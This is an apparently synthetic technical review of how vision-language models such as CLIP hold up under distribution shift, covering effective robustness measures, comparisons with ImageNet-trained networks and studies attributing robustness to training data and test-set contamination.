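# Vision-language foundation models under distribution shift: robustness, calibration and safe adaptation

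## Distribution shift, task-specific networks and vision-language models

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. The training data often includes hundreds of millions of images, mostly from the web, with whatever captions people wrote for them. Such models can label photographs, search an archive by description or answer questions about a medical scan, often without training on that particular task. Models of this broad kind are commonly called foundation models: a developer trains one once on a very large dataset, and other people adapt it to their own uses.

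The data a vision system processes in use rarely exactly matches the data used to train or tune it. This difference, called distribution shift, can greatly reduce the system's accuracy. Until recently, the standard vision system was a task-specific network, which learns one task from labelled examples. OpenAI's 2021 results for CLIP, a vision-language model, raised hopes that training on web-scale data would make vision systems more robust to distribution shift.

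### Kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a hospital trains a network on chest X-rays from its one scanner to sort them into healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The training images x and their labels y follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of image and label. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution is different when the network is used. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if anything may differ, learning from the training set is arguably pointless. To be useful, the definition therefore needs to specify which part of the distribution changed and which part stayed the same.

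If the hospital replaces the scanner, the new images have different contrast and sharpness, but the patients and their diagnoses stay the same. Here P(x) changes while P(y|x), the chance of each label given the image, stays fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a covariate being an input variable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Castro and colleagues call the scanner case acquisition shift, because the same anatomy is imaged differently. Their example is a model trained on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The patients also change in that example, so two shifts occur at once.

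Even if a hospital keeps the same scanner, pneumonia may become more common in winter while looking the same on X-rays. P(y) has then changed, but P(x|y), the appearance of each condition, has not. This is called label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine, and it changes the probability of disease for an identical image. In an example with invented numbers, a hazy patch is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with that patch a 36% chance of having it. If 30% do, the chance is 68%. A network whose confidence was right in summer is therefore underconfident about pneumonia in winter. Definitions of prevalence shift in the literature are sometimes inconsistent with this result. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues,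 2024) defines it with P(y|x) held fixed, which the arithmetic above rules out if the disease keeps its appearance.

Suppose a patient then arrives with a collapsed lung, for which the network has no label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, and *OODBench* (2026) defines it formally as a label having zero probability in training, P_train(y) = 0. If only the scanner is new, a correct answer still exists and the model should find it, but if the class is unknown, every available answer is wrong and, as Yang and colleagues put it, the model should make no prediction. New appearance and new categories can also occur together, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. Some authors, including Yang and colleagues, also use "label shift"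 for new classes, but below it means only a change in class frequencies.

The labels can also change meaning, for example when a second hospital grades disease on a different scale. Castro and colleagues see no clear fix for this other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

Telling the kinds of shift apart matters in practice. As Roschewitz and colleagues explain, a hospital can often correct for changed disease frequencies by lightly adjusting the model's output probabilities, but this assumes that nothing else has changed. If the real cause is a new scanner, the adjustment may drastically worsen calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The outputs alone may not reveal the cause, because a scanner change and a rise in disease can affect them in similar ways. In some cases the shift barely affects the outputs. Given 250 mammography exams, a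 statistical test on the model's outputs detected only 25% of the scanner changes that Roschewitz and colleagues simulated, while tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

### How a task-specific network learns

The standard example of a task-specific network is a ResNet, a widely used image network design, trained on ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million labelled training images. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer turns the features into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class. Training makes many passes through the data, adjusting all the weights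 slightly at each step to reduce this loss.

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label in the training images, even one unrelated to what the label means. The probabilities always sum to one over the fixed list of classes, so the network has to classify the collapsed lung as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis. Yang and colleagues note that such networks can assign unknown classes to known ones with high confidence.

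### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP replaces the fixed list with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a model to write the caption of each image. This worked, but the model learned slowly because the text people put next to images varies so much that the exact words are hard to predict. Training a model to match captions to images was far more efficient.

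The model has two encoders. The image encoder f (a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches) maps an image x to a vector, and the text encoder g maps a text t to a vector of the same length. Their match is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N numbers in all. The N true pairs should score high and the N² − N false ones low. Written out, the contrastive loss is

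```
s_ij = cos(f(x_i), g(t_j)) / T

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )
                + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ]
```

The first logarithm is the softmax loss for picking the right text for image i, and the second is the loss for picking the right image for text i. T is the temperature, a positive number that the model learns along with its weights. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

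Classification then needs no new training. For each class k, someone writes a short text t_k such as "a photo of a dog", and the model computes

```
p(k|x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(t_k)) / T) / Σ_j exp(cos(f(x), g(t_j)) / T)
```

This is zero-shot classification, in which the user supplies names or descriptions of the classes but no labelled examples. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the model has not trained on the dataset being classified. The model may still know the classes themselves; its 400 million web training images certainly included many dogs, for example.

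Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with three class texts, and T = 0.01. Dividing by T gives 28, 25 and 20. Only the differences matter, so the terms are in proportion to 1, e⁻³ (about 0.050) and e⁻⁸ (about 0.0003). The first class therefore gets 1/1.050, or about 95%, although its cosine similarity is only 0.03 higher than the second's. With T = 0.07, roughly where Radford and colleagues started training, the same similarities would give the first class 51%. Changing T strongly affects confidence but does not affect accuracy, because the ranking stays the same. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling at 100, so T cannot fall below 0.01. The probability compares the listed texts with one another and does not measure whether any of them fits the image. If the image matched every text worse by the same amount, with similarities of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10, the first class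 would still get 95%.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds, and a "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete. In Radford and colleagues' tests, putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5.

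### Models that answer in text

Generative vision-language models can write text, whereas CLIP can only score it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. In the common arrangement, described in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026), an image encoder, often CLIP's own, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. Another layer projects these vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens, which are words and word fragments. The projected vectors and the question's tokens form one sequence, which the language model continues with an answer. Some models instead keep the image out of the sequence and feed it to the language model through separate connections called cross-attention.

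Either way the answer comes out one token at a time, and its probability is a product:

```
P(t|x) = P(t_1|x) · P(t_2|t_1, x) · P(t_3|t_1, t_2, x) · …
```

Each factor depends on the image and the preceding words. By Bayes' rule, P(t|x) is proportional to P(t) · P(x|t), where P(t) is the language prior, the probability of the text without the image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. As text alone, "People are cooking in a kitchen" is more likely than the same sentence with "posing". If it were four times as likely (again an invented figure) and the image favoured "posing" by only three to one, the model would answer "cooking".

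Lin and colleagues show that keeping the prior P(t) gives the best score when the texts at test time are distributed like those in training. When the two distributions differ, keeping the prior does harm, so they divide some or all of it out, after estimating it from the model's responses to images of pure noise. Their derivation assumes label shift, with texts as the labels: P(x|t) stays the same and only P(t) changes.

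*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training loss explains why training doesn't teach a model to rely on the image. The difference in loss between the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it is exactly the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers in the data can be guessed from the question alone, this difference is small, and training only weakly favors the model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. This argument shows that the standard loss permits guessing, but experiments are needed to measure how much actual models guess.

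The experiments seem to disagree. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Lan and colleagues removed the images from three other benchmarks, and all seven of their open models fell to near chance. Part of the gap may come from the measure. Asadi and colleagues divide accuracy without the images by accuracy with them, which counts lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that normally scores 75% would keep a third of that by answering at random. The models differ too, but the questions probably matter most. One of Lan and colleagues' benchmarks asks whether a named object is in the picture, and the wording offers few clues to the answer, whereas some of the medical questions in *Mirage* come with a written case history.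 Ahmed and colleagues found a similar spread within a single study, where the accuracy gained from seeing the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points across ten domains. A generative model's benchmark score can therefore reflect mostly vision or mostly language, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

### The standard test sets

Most measurements of robustness in image classification start from ImageNet and change something about the pictures. Researchers usually take accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images as the reference accuracy and measure the loss from there.

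| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | Web photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images apart from the training set |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as possible |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes |
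| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, at five strengths |

Researchers score all of these on classes that ImageNet also has, so they test new appearance but not unknown classes. ImageNet-A results need careful interpretation because the images were selected to fool one particular network, a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 therefore scores very poorly by construction, and a model that simply makes different mistakes will look good by comparison.

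Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue in *WILDS* that the distribution shifts that researchers construct are clean to study but may not resemble those that deployed systems encounter. Their ten datasets instead contain shifts that arise in practice. The data include tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, with some hospitals and cameras held back for testing.

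## Measuring the robustness advantage over ImageNet-trained networks

Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 80% on ImageNet to 75% on a shifted test set, while network B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue that researchers should measure robustness separately from accuracy. Otherwise, anything that makes a network better at ImageNet will also look like a gain in robustness.

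### The accuracy line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were standard networks, trained on ImageNet with no special technique for robustness. All 78 did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people classify the two sets about equally well. When the networks' ImageNetV2 accuracy is plotted against their ImageNet accuracy, with both axes on a logit scale, the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. The line's r², the share of the variation it accounts for, rounds to 1.00. For ObjectNet it is 0.95. A standard network's ImageNet accuracy therefore predicts its accuracy on these sets quite well, almost regardless of its architecture.

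The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Written out, with a for the reference accuracy and β(a) for the accuracy that the line predicts under shift,

```
logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

logit(β(a)) = w · logit(a) + b

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(a)
```

The slope w and the intercept b come from a separate regression on the standard networks for each shifted test set. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, no matter how much accuracy it loses.

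The following example uses invented values, with w = 1 and b = −1. A network with 76% reference accuracy gives 3.17 right answers for every wrong one, and the logarithm of 3.17 is 1.15. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.15, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of about 54% on the shifted images. If the network actually scores 70% on them, its effective robustness is 16 points. For a network with 90% reference accuracy, the same line predicts 77%, so the expected loss is 13 points instead of 22. The plain drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of robustness, because it makes more accurate networks look more robust even when they sit exactly on the line.

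Effective robustness can also mislead, because a training technique can raise it while making the network less accurate on both test sets. Suppose a technique lowers the 76% network's accuracy to 60% on ImageNet, and from 54% to 50% on the shifted set. The line predicts 36% for a network at 60%, so the network now has 14 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it, or −4 points here. They found real cases like this among networks hardened against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. On a test that scores the worst of several nearly identical video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

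Most techniques did little for natural shifts, which involve new, unaltered images rather than digitally modified ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and it didn't help reliably. The most robust of the highly accurate networks gained 1.1 to 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

### CLIP against a ResNet-101 in 2021

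Researchers were used to gains like those when Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
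| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, provided the ResNet-101 lies near the accuracy line. The ImageNet-A figure greatly overstates CLIP's advantage, because the test images were selected to fool a ResNet-50, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network. A single line also doesn't fit the results on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance, while among stronger networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

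Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP models shrink the robustness gap by "up to 75%". The gap is the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven natural shifts, the five above and two made from video frames. The reduction depends heavily on the test set. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, so the gap shrinks by about half. On sketches, the losses are 51 and 16 points, so it shrinks by more than two thirds. Subtracting accuracies this way doesn't work for ImageNet-R, where CLIP appears to gain accuracy, because choosing among its 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

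Some of the average advantage comes from being able to name the classes, which has little to do with vision. One video test set has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers have to count an ImageNet network as right when it predicts baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. With CLIP they can write "person". Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on that set and by 8.3 on the other video set, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet. Users also get this benefit when they name their own classes.

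In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI proposed that ordinary networks "cheat" on ImageNet, like a student who revises only from past exam papers. On this account, CLIP's ImageNet score was a fairer guide to its accuracy on other datasets because it had not been trained for ImageNet. To test this, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. They did not conclude that ImageNet training causes the gap, since CLIP also differs from a ResNet in its training images and its use of language.

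### When ImageNet is home to only one of the models

The same experiment can also be read less favorably to CLIP. If training on ImageNet's labels adds 9 points on ImageNet and almost nothing elsewhere, then the ResNet-101's 76.2% includes a gain specific to ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP's 76.2% does not. Matching the two on ImageNet accuracy therefore compares CLIP with a network that is weaker everywhere else.

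Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference data can reverse the advantage. They trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared them with ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust. With held-out YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust had not been trained on the reference distribution, so their reference accuracy was low, and the accuracy predicted for them on ImageNetV2 was therefore low too.

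Their remedy is to control for accuracy on a reference set from each model's training data:

```
logit(β(a₁, a₂)) = w₁ · logit(a₁) + w₂ · logit(a₂) + b
```

Here a₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and a₂ is accuracy on images held out from the other training collection. Shi and colleagues labelled these images automatically by matching their captions to ImageNet class names. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above that plane. They fitted the plane to models trained on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two.

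Using a second reference alongside ImageNet nearly eliminated the robustness advantage. With ImageNet as the only reference, CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, were 11.0 points more robust on average than ImageNet models. With both references, the difference was within 0.1 points of zero. For the YFCC models, it fell from 4.2 points to 0.7. These averages cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, but not ImageNet-A.

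The results for models left out of the fit are more convincing than those for the fitted models, which are open to the objections that adding a second predictor always improves a regression on the data used to fit it, and that accuracy on LAION images partly just identifies which models trained on LAION. For ready-made LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, average effective robustness dropped from 22.6 points to 1.3. It dropped from 38.9 to −1.3 on sketches and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, where some effective robustness therefore remained.

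Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This conclusion covers only the models they could test, because their method requires knowing the training data. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP, so nobody outside the company can repeat the 2021 comparison this way. The method also controls for accuracy on web images. If those images include many drawings, a model trained on them will score well on both web images and drawings, and the control will remove credit for its accuracy on drawings. That is appropriate for testing whether CLIP's training method adds robustness beyond its data, but it doesn't explain how the data produced the accuracy.

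### Which number a buyer needs

None of this changes how many images CLIP classifies correctly. Someone who needs to classify sketches and has only the two 2021 models to choose from is choosing between 60% and 25% accuracy, and neither Shi and colleagues' correction nor effective robustness matters to that choice. In the example at the start, network B (76%) is a better choice than network A (75%) if the shifted images are the ones that matter, even though A has higher effective robustness.

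Effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference is useful to a buyer mainly as a warning that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy can be badly misleading. Such a ranking would have rated CLIP and the ResNet-101 as equal. The two-reference measure is more useful to a developer deciding how to train a model. On Shi and colleagues' evidence, a developer who already has a good collection of images shouldn't expect contrastive training by itself to add much robustness.

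The best evidence for a buyer is accuracy on a sample of the images the system will actually process. With as few as 400 labelled images and an accuracy around 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. That is small enough to detect differences as large as most of those in the 2021 table, though not the one on ImageNetV2.

### Stronger opponents than a ResNet-101

The ResNet-101 was already an old design in 2021, and image encoders have improved a lot since. *DINOv3* (2025) compares an encoder trained on images alone, also called DINOv3, with caption-trained encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The comparison uses linear probes, meaning that each encoder stays frozen and only a linear classifier on top of it learns from ImageNet's labels. None of the results in the table are therefore zero-shot.

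| Encoder (what it learned from) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (labelled images) | 89.5 | 94.3 | not given | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| Perception Encoder (captions) | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (captions) | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 (images only) | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |

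DINOv3, which is trained without captions, comes within about a point of SigLIP 2 on renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches and beats it on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Captions are evidently not necessary for this level of accuracy under shift. DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, was 11 points behind SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-R.

ViT-22B is the closest model in the table to a conventional supervised network, but it trained on billions of labelled images, not on ImageNet's 1.28 million. Perception Encoder scores 5 to 6 points higher than ViT-22B on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet and 2 points lower on ImageNet-R. The ViT-22B figures come from a slightly different procedure, so gaps of this size are only suggestive. They are still much smaller than CLIP's leads of 40 and 51 points over the ResNet-101 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Most of the advantage reported for CLIP in 2021 therefore disappears against a label-trained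 network with comparable resources, at least once both models have seen ImageNet's labels. Someone replacing an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet may still see gains like those of 2021.

The table in *DINOv3* also shows that ImageNet accuracy is now a poor predictor of accuracy on the other test sets. Web-DINO, another image-only encoder, scores 1.4 points below DINOv2 on ImageNet, 5.5 points below it on ImageNet-R and 3.3 points above it on ObjectNet. No single line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift can predict both of the last two results, as one would expect from Shi and colleagues' argument when models have trained on different images.

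### Generative models as classifiers

Unlike the models discussed so far, which score a fixed list of classes, a generative vision-language model writes its answer, and the evaluator has to decide which class that answer means. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on ImageNet and found that the scores depend heavily on how answers are matched to classes and on errors in ImageNet's labels.

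Annotators relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, listing every ImageNet class they could see. They rejected the original label in nearly 10% of the images and found no ImageNet class in a further 4%. The table gives each generative model's score in the answer format where it scored higher.

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 90.1 | 90.0 |
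| EfficientNetV2-XL | supervised | 85.3 | 86.5 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | contrastive | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | generative | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | generative | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | generative | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 | generative | 37.1 | 47.9 |

The new labels cut GPT-4o's deficit against EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. EVA-02 gained nothing, apparently because it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its classes. On single-object images whose original label the annotators rejected, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Here again, the original labels seem to favour the model trained on ImageNet, which has some bearing on the 2021 comparison. If better labels raised zero-shot CLIP's reference accuracy by 3 points, as they did for SigLIP 2, the illustrative line from earlier would predict about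 4 points more accuracy under shift, reducing CLIP's effective robustness by the same amount.

Kisel and colleagues go further, attributing much of the generative models' reported weakness to bad labels and bad test procedure. The evidence better supports attributing some of it, rather than much, to labels. The new scoring is more lenient because it accepts any class present in the image. It also counts every answer as right on the 4% of images with no valid class, which helps weak models most. On images with one object and an undisputed label, GPT-4o scored 86% and EVA-02 96%. The new labels also contain errors, though. When annotators rechecked the hardest cases with several anonymous suggestions to consider, they confirmed or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

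The answer format matters even more. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among four classes with random wrong options. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes. InternVL3.5 gave answers that were not on the list for only 1% of images, but LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27%, and it scored 43% on the full set when those answers counted as wrong. Mapping each of them to the class name with the most similar text embedding raised its score to 53%, and dropping the list and mapping free answers in the same way gave 62%. GPT-4o did worse with free answers, at 71%, so no single format is fair to every model.

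Smaller choices can lower scores just as much. LLaVA-OneVision's score on the 625-image sample fell from 43% to 8% when it was asked for a class number instead of a name. Sending ten images in one request lowered its score by 15 points but hardly affected GPT-4o's. When all ten images came from the same class, however, GPT-4o's score rose from 76% to 86%, because it tended to give the whole batch one label.

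Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because problems with the programming interface made GPT-5 hard to test, so their scores probably understate what current generative models can do. They also tested only on ImageNet, which supplies the reference accuracy but not the accuracy under shift. Measuring accuracy under shift properly would require the same format, including the number of options, on every test set. Going from four options to 1,000 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 25 points without any shift, twice what the ResNet-101 lost on ImageNetV2.

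## How training data accounts for the robustness

CLIP differed from the ResNet-101 of the 2021 comparison in at least five ways: it had far more training images, those images came from different sources, captions replaced class labels, the loss was contrastive, and users could describe the classes in their own words. Any of these might explain its high accuracy under shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined all five and concluded that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of the effect. They measured effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference, so their conclusion concerns why CLIP models lie above the line of ImageNet-trained networks.

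### Separating captions, loss and dataset size

On dataset size, Fang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including those of Taori and colleagues, in which researchers trained networks on random subsets of a dataset. Training on a smaller subset lowers accuracy on both the reference set and the shifted set, but the network stays on the same line. More images of the same kind therefore raise accuracy under shift without raising effective robustness.

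To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They trained CLIP models on these image-text pairs, and classifiers with the same ResNet-50 encoder on the same images and their class labels. On most shifted test sets, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

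The CLIP model trained on half a million captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and it may have learned very little language from so few captions. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. Accuracy rose, but effective robustness did not.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the web images and removing nearly all the language. They started from an encoder trained on the images of YFCC-15M with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text and trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9%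 and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

The contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. Encoders trained on ImageNet's images alone, each with one of several contrastive methods, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as mixing in random guesses would.

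That leaves the composition of the training data. The argument works largely by elimination, so it doesn't show which images matter or why.

### The dispute over captions

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, dispute the claim that the loss hardly matters. They labelled web images by searching the captions for class names, then trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on the labelled images. Classifiers trained on LAION or CC12M (12 million captioned web images) were sometimes more robust than CLIP models trained on the same dataset, but those trained on YFCC were always less robust. So neither loss is better in general, but the choice can matter for a given dataset.

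How the training images were selected also mattered. A CLIP model trained on 2 million random YFCC images kept 45% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift, while one trained on 2.2 million YFCC images whose captions matched Feuer and colleagues' list of class terms kept 65%. The second model was also more accurate on ImageNet (16.7% against 11.9%). Higher ImageNet accuracy tends to raise the percentage kept, but this difference probably doesn't explain the full 20-point gap.

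Feuer and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about good models from accuracies this low, so they built a task with only 100 classes, on which both kinds of model can do well. An ordinary classifier trained on 124,000 labelled images of these classes, some from ImageNet and over 50,000 newly gathered from Flickr, scored 80.1% on the validation images and 33.3% on average across four shifted test sets. Adding 454,000 LAION images with labels taken from their captions raised these scores to 81.1% and 43.8%. Adding 375,000 YFCC images in the same way gave 77.3% and 36.1%. The loss and the encoder were the same each time, so the added data produced the 10-point gain under shift with LAION. This result supports the main conclusion of Fang and colleagues, whose work Feuer and colleagues criticise.

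The two groups also disagree less about captions than the titles of their papers suggest. Feuer and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly indirectly, by selecting images and serving as labels. The contrastive loss seems to add tolerance of bad labels. When the only training data were caption-labelled LAION or YFCC images, the ordinary classifiers learned nothing, while CLIP models reached about 40% accuracy on the validation images. A developer who has only messy web data may therefore need contrastive training to benefit from its variety. But the results of DINOv3, an image-only encoder, show that such data can also be used without captions.

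### Near-duplicates of the test images

If the training images explain CLIP's robustness, the reason may be that the web data include the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches that nothing in LAION closely resembled to as much as 69% on sketches with a copy in LAION.

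This correlation could have other causes, because common objects are both easier to recognize and more likely to have lookalikes online. So the researchers removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. Their rule was

```
remove x if, for some test image t:   s(x, t) > max_z s(z, t)
```

Here x is a LAION image, z ranges over ImageNet's training images, and s is the cosine similarity between a CLIP image encoder's features for two images. After the pruning, no remaining LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image is, so by this measure the test set is as dissimilar to the new CLIP model's training data as it is to ImageNet's.

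For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of 201 million training images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14% on the sketches, so pruning reduced CLIP's effective robustness there from about 36 points to about 31. For ImageNet-R, the rule removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the other test sets, it removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy by less than half a point.

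Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of the advantage. But if the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the rule removes similar sketches of dogs and can leave many sketches of cats, and of dogs drawn differently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out this limitation themselves, and in 2023 they doubted that anyone could define a category such as "sketch" clearly enough to remove every example.

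### Images of the same kind as the test set

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, studied domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Domain contamination is the presence in the training data of images of the same kind as a test set that is supposed to be unfamiliar. They found that at least 7.9% of the 2023 experiment's data were renditions before pruning, and at least 6.4% were afterwards.

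The researchers counted an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as a photograph does, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. They put mixed and unclear cases into a third, ambiguous class. One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, and the researchers used 13,000 of them to train classifiers based on CLIP. They set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions.

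These strict thresholds left 57 million images in a set called LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition, and excluded almost two thirds of LAION-200M from both. The researchers filtered the test sets in the same way because these were also mixed. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for example, the annotator judged only 859 to be clear renditions.

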